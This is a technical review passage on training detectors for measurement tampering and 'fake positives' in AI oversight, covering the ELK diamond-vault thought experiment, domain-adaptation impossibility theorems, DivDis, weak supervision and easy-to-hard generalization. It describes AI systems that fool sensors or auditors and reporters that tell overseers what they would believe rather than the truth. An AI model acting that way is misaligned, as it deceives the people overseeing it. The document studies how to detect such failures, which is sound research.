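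Trusted examples can still eliminate some rules. In the version of the running example with 80 hand-checked programs that passed their tests but were bad, the trusted labels eliminate the rule "passes its tests". But they fit the rule "has none of the bugs that occur in short programs", which gives wrong answers for long programs whose only bugs are kinds that don't occur in short ones.

### Why weak labels do not break the tie

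The untrusted data also include a test result for every long program. Of the 60,000 long submissions that passed, 12,000 might be fake positives, or all 60,000 might work. If no short program is a fake positive, the program texts, test results and trusted labels are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the true labels of those 12,000 programs, which nobody has.

The proof therefore still applies when the learner also receives the test results. The disputed programs are 20% of those that passed, so under one of the accounts the classifier is wrong about at least 10% of passing programs. If a detector flags 9,000 of the 12,000 disputed programs, its recall on fake positives is 75% under the first account, but all 9,000 flags are false alarms under the second.

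The rules "the outcome occurred" and "the measurements indicate that it occurred" both fit the data. An engineer can choose between them only by assuming something about how the measurements go wrong. Gold Loss Correction, for example, assumes that the tests miss bad long programs as often as bad short ones. Training directly on the test results amounts to assuming that they are never wrong. This assumption favours the second rule, which matches every label, over the first, which conflicts with 12,000 of them.

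### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment with the same structure, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a camera's view and a plan for operating the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. But a plan could produce a good-looking video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

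To predict the video accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that uses these computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on plans simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

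- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

On simple plans, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a complex plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

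This is a problem for the view that a pretrained model already holds the answer. Even if the truth is present in the activations, the labels have to distinguish it from everything else in the activations that fits the labels. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that many reporters besides these two would fit the training questions.

Mistakes in the trusted labels make the problem worse. If hand checkers wrongly accept 10 of 1,000 programs, the rule "a checker would accept this" matches all 1,000 labels and "this program works" matches only 990, so training would favour the wrong rule instead of leaving the two tied.

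Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, and they do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case. They look for one through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Many add a penalty that should be lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator. One penalises abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond, and raises it faster at each attempt. Once the screen is fast enough to go up between two frames, the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe",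 while the direct translator's answer stays the same.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to penalising abrupt changes, in which the predictor represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" then changes its activations slightly but their meaning greatly, so the direct translator would be the reporter with abrupt changes. Another proposal was to penalise reporters that use many of the predictor's activations, but predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out what is true. These counterexamples show that neither penalty is guaranteed to work, but they are not evidence that the penalties would usually fail.

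### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means training on labelled cases from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target, from which the learner has only unlabelled cases. In the running example, the short programs are the source and the long ones the target. Researchers have proposed various conditions under which this should work. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three:

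- Covariate shift: P(Y|X) is the same in both distributions.
- Similar inputs: for any two classifiers that the learner might choose, the cases on which they disagree are about equally common in both distributions.
- A shared good classifier: at least one classifier that the learner might choose has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that the last two conditions together are enough. A classifier's source and target errors then differ by at most λ + d, where λ is the lowest sum of the two errors that any single classifier can achieve and d measures how much the source and target inputs differ.

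The new theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. If covariate shift holds along with only one of them, then for any learner and any number of examples, there are distributions and a labelling rule for which the learner's target error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

Suppose a learner considers only classifiers that label programs good below some length and bad above it. The trusted programs all work and have an odd number of lines, while the target programs all have an even number. The two sets have nearly the same spread of lengths, so the inputs count as similar. No length occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whether the target programs all work or all fail. The training data are the same in both cases, and every classifier is wrong about at least half of the target programs in one case or the other.

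The other theorem is closer to the running example. A classifier that really recognised working programs would do well on both short and long ones, so a shared good classifier may exist, but short and long programs are very different inputs. The proof uses two labelling rules that disagree on the whole target distribution, which is the argument above with q = 1 and gives an error of one half. Covariate shift holds for the true labels of code, but by this theorem it does not help to choose between the rules.

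Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can help in one situation and harm in another, even when the two look the same during training. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and a classifier labels them 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The trusted inputs are spread evenly, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, so the classifier labels every target input 0. Weighting the trusted examples to resemble the target moves the threshold to 1, so it labels every target input 1. Reweighting therefore reduces the error from 100% to zero if the true target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

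Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduce the number of labelled source examples needed. But even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target distributions are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Underspecification

These theorems concern what could go wrong for some labelling rule. Other research examines what ordinary training produces when several rules fit. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. Such models may behave very differently outside that distribution.

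One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, but the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

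They also prove a result about a simple kind of neural network, in the limit of many neurons and many examples. Two such networks that differ only in their random initial weights have practically the same error on the training distribution, but for either network there is a small shift of the inputs that greatly increases its error and hardly changes the other's. In their calculations, the shift roughly tripled the error.

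Large networks vary in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. But changing the seed produces only a few of the models that fit the training data, so small differences between seeds do not show that the data determine what a classifier learns.

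### How often the worst case happens

One reply to the proof is that it considers only the worse of two rules. Real learners have inductive biases, tendencies to choose some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and these may usually favour the true rule. Suppose f is the true rule in 95% of tasks like this one and g in the other 5%. A learner that always chooses f has an average error of 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, although its worst-case error is still 40%.

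The reply is sound, but it makes success depend on a particular learner's bias on a particular task. Roger and colleagues expect training on the trusted set to work when the distributions are not too different and the truth is easier to compute than the combined result of the measurements. Otherwise, a learner biased towards easily computed rules may learn the wrong one.

Roger and colleagues found an example of this in a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets. The task was to distinguish stories in which the system really met its target from those in which it only deceived the auditors. Probes trained on simple trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5 on the harder ones, so they tended to score the deceptions above the real successes. In many of the harder stories, the system made real profits through hacking or forgery, which superficially resembles tampering.

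The other reply is that the proof assumes there are no labels from the disputed region. A single correct label there is enough to decide between f and g. With q = 0.4, ten randomly chosen target cases have a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of missing the region. With q = 0.01, it takes about 300 random labels to reduce that chance to 5%. Other information may also help, such as several measurements that are hard to fool at the same time. An engineer can avoid choosing between f and g by letting the detector abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

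### Training classifiers to disagree

If correct labels for target cases are very expensive, it makes sense to spend them where the possible rules disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method for this, called DivDis. They give the example of training photographs in which all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and a labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which one to keep. The method has three steps:

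1. Train one network with several heads, which are separate output layers on shared features. Every head has to fit the trusted labels, but the heads also have to give different answers on unlabelled target cases.
2. Find the target cases on which the heads differ most, and obtain correct labels for a few of them.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The quantity to minimise in the first step is

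L = Σ CE(h_i) + λ₁ Σ I(h_i; h_j) + λ₂ Σ KL(h_i).

CE(h_i) is the usual penalty for head i's errors on the trusted set, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The KL term prevents a head from giving nearly every target case the same label, by penalising it if its overall share of each label is far from an expected share. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled target cases:

I(h_i; h_j) = Σ p(a,b) ln[p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))],

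where p(a,b) is the share of cases to which head i gives label a and head j gives label b. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent. If each head flags half of the cases, it is ln 2 = 0.69 when they always agree and also when they always disagree. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a second head that simply reverses the first one's answers on the target cases, using the same feature.

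Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training images, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and using target labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to disagree. With four target labels, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining and one other method did with 128.

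It also did well at detecting tumours in images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, with 90.4% accuracy compared with 71.0% for FixMatch and 86.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It did less well on celebrity portraits, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An earlier method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

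### What disagreement can and cannot find

A follow-up paper, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), shows how much these results depend on the unlabelled data. It defines the spurious ratio as the share of cases on which a misleading rule gives the correct label. DivDis did best when this ratio was 0.5 in the unlabelled data, while D-BAT, a related method that rewards direct disagreement, did best when it was zero. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1.

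In the running example, "passes its tests" gives the correct label for 88% of long submissions. The mutual information between this rule and "works" is 0.39, so DivDis would penalise the pair of heads that the engineer wants. It would favour a second head that is less closely related to the test results than "works" is.

Disagreement between heads also does not alone guarantee that any head is right. Suppose there are four target programs and all work. Six heads each flag a different pair of programs as bad, and a seventh flags all four. Any two heads agree on at most two programs, so the heads are diverse, but none is right about more than two. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version, in which n target cases can have 2n − 1 such labellings.

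The method therefore needs a network whose inductive biases already favour useful features. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best pretrained network in their tests with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Adding more heads did not make up for this. On the bird photographs, DivDis with the second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even counting only the best head. Unlike ordinary training, though, the method does not require the right rule to be the one the network would learn by default.

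The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea for the vault, which was to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some would be honest. In its counterexample, the human simulator needs far fewer activations than the direct translator. Nearly every subset large enough for the direct translator is therefore also large enough for the human simulator, so all the reporters may learn to simulate a person instead of reporting the truth.

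Even if one head has learned the right rule, somebody has to identify that head. Lee and colleagues could do this easily because anyone with the right reference book can name a bird. In the running example, the heads would disagree about long programs that the hand checkers could not judge. But Lee and colleagues used only 16 labels in most of their experiments, and a team of experts might be able to spend a week on each of 16 programs, though never on each of 100,000.

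## How many trusted labels make the untrusted data redundant?

Correct labels for 16 long programs might be enough to choose between two detectors, and correct labels for all 100,000 would make the test results unnecessary. The crossover point is somewhere in between. It is the number of trusted labels at which a classifier trained on them alone does as well as one trained on the weak labels. Estimates range from a few dozen to well over 1,000, partly because researchers count the labels differently.

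### The case against weak supervision

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of training a language model on weak labels. One was ordinary fine-tuning. Two used clean examples, either to reweight the weak labels, as in the method of Ren and colleagues, or to correct them. The other two, BOND and COSINE, used self-training. The eight datasets included news articles, film reviews and chemistry papers, and most of the weak labels came from simple rules such as keyword searches.

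Developers usually use a clean validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training, even for methods like these that seem to need only weak labels. Zhu and colleagues compared clean validation sets with weakly labelled ones. All five methods did better than the rules that had produced the weak labels when the validation set was clean, but barely better when it was weakly labelled. Settings chosen using the weakly labelled set were no better than random ones.

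The stopping time matters because a pretrained model fits the weak labels, including their errors, later in training. Early on, its predictions match the correct labels better than the weak ones, because pretraining biases it towards general patterns rather than the rules' shortcuts. The model scores higher on a weakly labelled validation set at the later stage, so that set cannot show when to stop.

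Engineers who have clean examples for validation could train on them instead. Zhu and colleagues trained one model on weakly labelled data with COSINE, using some clean examples for validation, and fine-tuned another directly on the same number of clean examples. COSINE did better with fewer than 5 examples per class. With 10 per class, direct fine-tuning was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets. To get ahead at classifying relations between words, it needed 10 to 20 per class. For finding names in text, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, where 400 was 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

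When models were trained first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as COSINE and the reweighting method, and sometimes better, while using much less computation. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 clean sentences for finding names, including the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

The most useful clean examples were those that contradicted the weak labels. The second stage worked best when the clean and weak labels agreed on about half of the clean examples, and much less well when they agreed on more than 70%. In the running example, the tests and the hand checkers agree on 880 of the 1,000 short programs, or 88%. An engineer might therefore do better to use the 120 disagreements and only 120 of the agreements.

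### When the crossover comes later

Zhang and colleagues responded in *Stronger Than You Think* with BoxWrench, a benchmark of harder datasets. They too found crossover points below 200 labels on four of six older datasets. But the crossover was above 1,000 labels on Amazon31 and Banking77, and direct training never caught up on Claude9, a set of legal clauses.

Some of this difference is due to the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues counted labels per class, while BoxWrench counts them in total. Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are about 13 per class, close to the earlier estimate of 10. Amazon31 has 31 classes, so 1,000 labels are about 32 per class, which disagrees more clearly with that estimate. A detector has two classes, so 10 per class would be 20 labels in total.

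Class imbalance further raises the number of trusted labels needed. More than 90% of the cases in Claude9 belong to one class, so 1,000 randomly chosen labels include fewer than 100 from the other eight classes combined. Detectors often face more extreme imbalance. If one output in 1,000 is bad, an engineer has to label about 10,000 random outputs to find ten bad ones. The engineer can use a rule to search all the untrusted data for likely cases with almost no effort, but could also use the rule to choose which outputs to check by hand, and then train directly on those.

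Labels cost more when they require expertise. If only a lawyer can judge a clause, a few rules may be cheaper than 1,000 labels. But Zhu and colleagues point out that writing rules takes people who understand the subject and can turn their knowledge into programs, so labelling some examples may be faster and cheaper.

Better rules also raise the crossover. On ChemProt, a dataset about chemicals and proteins, a majority vote of the original rules was right only 55% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues improved the rules, the crossover rose from 800 labels to 1,600. However, the rule writers for BoxWrench could consult 250 clean examples (24 for Claude9), which the crossover figures don't include. Giving direct training the same extra examples would lower the crossover.

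The crossover can come late even when the weak labels help only a little. On Amazon31, the two approaches performed almost equally well with the whole validation set, so a slight improvement to either one could move the crossover by hundreds of labels.

### The earlier dispute over unlabelled data

Researchers in semi-supervised learning had a similar argument several years earlier. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) suspected that other researchers had put too little effort into the classifiers they trained on labelled data alone. Oliver's team ran 1,000 tuning trials for each semi-supervised method and 1,000 for a classifier that used only the labelled images.

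An earlier study reported that, on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, unlabelled images reduced one method's error from 34.85% to 12.36%. When the versions with and without unlabelled images were tuned equally, the reduction was from 20.26% to 16.37%. The best semi-supervised method reached 13.13%, but the same network reached 12.09% without any unlabelled CIFAR-10 images when it was first trained on ImageNet, another collection of labelled photographs. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised this error only to 12.91%.

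This kind of pretraining did not work well for photographs of house numbers, but unlabelled images reduced the error there from 12.83% to 5.35%. However, when many of the unlabelled images showed classes absent from the labelled set, some methods did worse than training on the labelled images alone.

Oliver and colleagues therefore recommend semi-supervised learning mainly where engineers have no similar labelled dataset for pretraining, have enough labels to measure accuracy well, and have labelled a random sample of the unlabelled pool. A trusted set of short programs does not meet the last condition.

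### Comparisons with large pretrained models

Large pretrained models have strengthened the case for direct training. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared semi-supervised methods with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*. On ImageNet, the semi-supervised method FixMatch reached 71.5% accuracy with 10% of the labels and the other images unlabelled, while a version of CLIP tuned on 2% of the labels reached 74.0%. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, FixMatch was about five percentage points ahead with 250 labels. These comparisons do not show whether unlabelled data would also help a pretrained model.

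Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, compared the same pretrained models trained with and without unlabelled images. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone gave an average accuracy of 55.7% for CLIP and 56.0% for another image model, DINOv2. Four existing semi-supervised methods, which also used the unlabelled images, ranged from 53.7% to 59.7% with CLIP and from 47.6% to 50.2% with DINOv2.

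Unlabelled images helped when several fine-tuned models voted on their labels and a new model learned from those labels, which raised the averages to 60.5% and 61.2%. But part of the gain came from combining CLIP with DINOv2. When all the voters were versions of the same pretrained model, the averages were 59.3% for CLIP and 56.7% for DINOv2. The unlabelled images therefore served mainly to transfer what CLIP had learned to DINOv2.

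Experiments with weak labels from language models have had mixed results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to recognise tweets about specific cyber threats. Training on 1,497 human labels gave F1 scores 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points higher than training on 11,451 labels from Llama-3.3-70B. Pooling the two sets gave a lower score than the human labels alone for three of the four models. The pooled data were 88% weak labels, so training on the weak labels first and the human ones afterwards might have worked better.

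Filtering can remove some of the errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that discarding uncertain labels or combining several answers recovered only 60% to 75% of the performance lost by replacing correct labels with a language model's. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, had more success using a few labelled examples to train a classifier that judges whether a language model's reasoning is valid, then fine-tuning the model on the reasoning that passed. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as one trained on 10 to 15 times more labelled data.

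The evidence closest to AI oversight comes from content moderation. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025), a small classifier trained on 2,000 labelled examples plus unlabelled ones scored 85.6% on WildGuard, a moderation dataset, only 1.4 percentage points less than with the whole dataset labelled. On another moderation dataset, the unlabelled examples no longer seemed to help when there were more labels.

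### Choosing how to spend a labelling budget

If weak labels are cheap but not free, a developer must decide how many weak and how many correct labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no questions about text. They assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a correct one, and fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on weak labels and then on correct ones. The table gives the best mix for each budget, where 1 unit buys one correct label.

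| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget is small, buying ten times as many weak labels works better than buying correct ones, which would be too few to train the model well. Correct labels are the better choice with a large budget, because errors in the weak labels then limit accuracy. A mixture of the two does best for budgets in between.

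Stronger models seem to need fewer correct labels. On exam questions, training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but it elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels. Mallen and Belrose treat the GPT-4o-mini result as weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently from their own training. The result is consistent with the view that a pretrained model already holds the answer.

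### The trusted labels that nobody counts

Many studies understate how many trusted labels their methods use. Oliver and colleagues found that researchers who trained on 1,000 labelled images of house numbers often kept about 7,000 more for validation. An engineer with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

A realistic validation set may be too small to choose between methods. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n random examples is likely to be from its true value:

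P(|measured error − true error| < p) > 1 − 2e^(−2np²).

For a 95% chance that an estimate is within one percentage point of the true value, 2e^(−2np²) must equal 0.05 with p = 0.01. This gives n = ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. With 200 held-back programs, the same formula gives a 95% chance only of being within 9.6 points. The formula is conservative, and the difference between two methods is easier to measure when both are tested on the same examples, because their estimates tend to be off in the same direction. But when Oliver and colleagues measured these differences on realistically small validation sets, the noise was still larger than the gaps between the methods.

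Other fields have the same problem. According to *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), researchers who study learning from confirmed positive cases alone usually tune their methods on validation sets that include confirmed negative ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds that most work on training examples with several candidate labels each assumes a separate dataset with exact labels. In studies of noisy labels, as *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes, researchers often report a model's best test accuracy from any time during training. An engineer without test labels could not tell when to stop training to get that accuracy.

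Producing weak labels can also involve trusted ones. Mallen and Belrose count validation labels in their budgets, but not the 8,000 correct labels used to fine-tune the small models that produced their weak labels. Kurniawan and colleagues used human labels for 400 tweets from their own dataset and 600 from other datasets to choose the language model that would label the rest.

Tuning is possible without labels. Zhang and colleagues ranked the possible settings for their image models by seven measures of a model's features and predictions on unlabelled images, such as how clearly the images formed groups, and chose the settings with the best average rank. Accuracy was on average 2.6 percentage points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for random settings. This method relies on good classifiers producing clear groups, so it might also favour a detector that had learned to separate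 passing programs from failing ones.

### Why the crossover may not exist in oversight

In nearly all of these comparisons, the clean labels come from the same distribution as the test cases, so each additional label provides more information about those cases. In some of Mallen and Belrose's datasets, the two distributions differ slightly. If the trusted set contains only short programs, extra labels may stop helping well before the detector works on long ones.

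Suppose that a detector trained on short programs never gets above 80% accuracy on long submissions, however many short programs people check. The test results alone are right for 88% of the long submissions, so the detector never overtakes them in accuracy. Among the 60,000 submissions that passed, however, the test results are no better than chance, and a detector trained on a few hundred short programs might beat them with an AUROC of 0.6. Whether trusted labels can make the untrusted ones redundant therefore depends on whether we measure accuracy on all long submissions or AUROC on those that passed.

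In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), researchers trained models to match text to accounting regulations, using either 1,616 pairs labelled by people or 4,930 pairs on which several language models agreed. The human labels gave better results on regulations that appeared in training. On 25 regulations absent from training, the language models' labels gave higher success rates: 40% against 36% for one version of the system, and 48% against 32% for the other. The larger difference amounts to only four regulations, and the confidence intervals overlap.

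*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) describes a larger set of tests in which the labelled data come from some sources and the test cases from others. For most of the datasets, the methods could also learn from unlabelled target cases. But the researchers used a labelled validation set from outside the training distribution to choose settings and stopping times, which an engineer with only short trusted programs could not do.

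To settle the question for oversight, researchers would need tasks whose hard cases have correct labels that can be hidden during training. They could vary the number of easy trusted labels from ten to 10,000, and separately add between zero and a few hundred labels for randomly chosen hard cases. At each combination, they would train the same pretrained model in two ways, once on the trusted labels alone and once on the weak labels followed by the trusted ones. They would count every correct label, including those used for tuning or for writing rules, and run the final test only on hard cases that pass every measurement. If training on easy labels alone matched the two-stage training, the untrusted data would be redundant. If it levelled off below that, researchers could measure how many hard labels it takes to replace the untrusted data, and engineers could compare the cost of those labels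 with the benefit.

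## Does training on easy trusted cases carry over to hard ones?

A detector trained on short programs is useful for oversight only if it also works on long ones. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on cases easy enough to label reliably, in the hope that the trained model also works on harder ones. Two studies from 2024 found that language models often generalize this way. Later studies found that this generalization weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, and can fail when something other than the truth stands out in the hard cases.

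### The favourable results of 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models easy questions to learn from and tested them on hard ones. Their four datasets covered school science (ARC), high school and college science and mathematics (part of MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. Their main model, Llama-2 70B, learned from eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, or from 160 examples through fine-tuning or a linear probe.

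They measured success by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, on no examples and on hard examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, SGR is 80%.

With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset. High school examples recovered 97% of the gap on college questions, but the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 59 percentage points, and the intervals for StrategyQA and GSM8K are even wider. Only some of the ARC estimates are precise, such as 96% plus or minus 10 for school grade. The other intervals are wide partly because training of any kind helped so little. Over all the MMLU questions, ten examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%, so an error of one point in the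 accuracy after easy training would change SGR by about 12 points.

SGR also fell as the gap widened. On the college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy labels also did better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. As an explanation, Hase and colleagues suggest that a few examples, whatever their difficulty, draw out knowledge the model already has. They could not rule out that the models had seen the hard test questions during pretraining.

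In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which are closer to detectors because here they are classifiers that score solutions. They trained the models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to judge solutions at all five levels.

One use of the reward model is weighted voting, in which a language model writes many solutions to a problem and each solution's vote counts in proportion to the reward model's score. One level 5 problem asked how far a robot travels in 90 seconds if it needs 2.5 hours for a kilometre. The wrong answer, 36 metres, came up 139 times and the right one, 10 metres, 99 times. The reward model gave low scores to solutions that confused hours with seconds, so the weighted totals were 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one. On 500 test problems of all levels, weighted voting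 over 1,024 solutions per problem reached 52.5% accuracy, while a plain majority vote over 256 solutions reached 46.0%. The advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that models that judge solutions generalize better than models that write them.

They also used a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, above the previous best of 33.0%, which used labels from all levels. Nearly all of this gain was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems solved out of roughly 260.

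The results on code are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. On 300 interview-level problems, a single attempt by their 34-billion-parameter model succeeded 5.3% of the time. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 18.3% of the problems, and the reward model's choice succeeded on 10.7%, so it achieved a bit over 40% of the possible improvement. Of 100 competition problems, eight had a correct program among the 16, and the reward model chose a correct one for three of them. The experiment used tests to determine which programs were correct, so it cannot show whether such a reward model would catch fake positives.

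Training on hard problems can even harm a small model's performance. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level 4 competition problems after practising only on levels 1 to 3, but 12.5% after practising on all levels. A small model may learn little from problems it almost never solves, but a detector receives correct labels even for cases it gets wrong.

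### Grading difficulty with thousands of models

These studies mostly divided questions into two or three levels that people had defined. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models had actually performed. They collected results from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, and analysed them with item response theory, which examination boards use to grade test questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

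P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i))),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the question is two units harder, the chance falls to 12%. Fitting the formula to all the answers gives estimates of every θ and β together. The resulting order hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues used only a quarter of the models.

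They then split each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, and compared accuracy on the other nine bins with accuracy before fine-tuning. Training usually helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins but deteriorated quickly from the middle of the range onwards. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

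The pattern recurred across model sizes and families, which makes it more convincing than any single comparison. Some bins were small, with 117 questions each for ARC and about 76 for the smallest dataset. Results also varied between datasets. On ARC, training made almost no difference anywhere. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, but the Llama models mostly did not.

Accuracy can fall below the baseline for reasons other than the difficulty gap. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, every model's accuracy dropped, so they substituted correct solutions written by language models. The style of the training answers can evidently lower accuracy by itself. The seven models could also already follow instructions, so further training had less ability to draw out than it did in the base model that Hase and colleagues used.

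The two teams also used different baselines, with Hase and colleagues comparing easy training with hard training, and Kordi and colleagues comparing easy training with no training. If fine-tuning on any narrow set of questions lowers accuracy by three points, easy training would look as good as hard training in the first comparison and harmful in the second.

### Easy for people and easy for models

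Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty barely correlate with difficulty for models, with most correlations below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. However, the MATH questions all came from the highest human-rated difficulty level, which would weaken any correlation.

A third-grade question in ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another is in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro.

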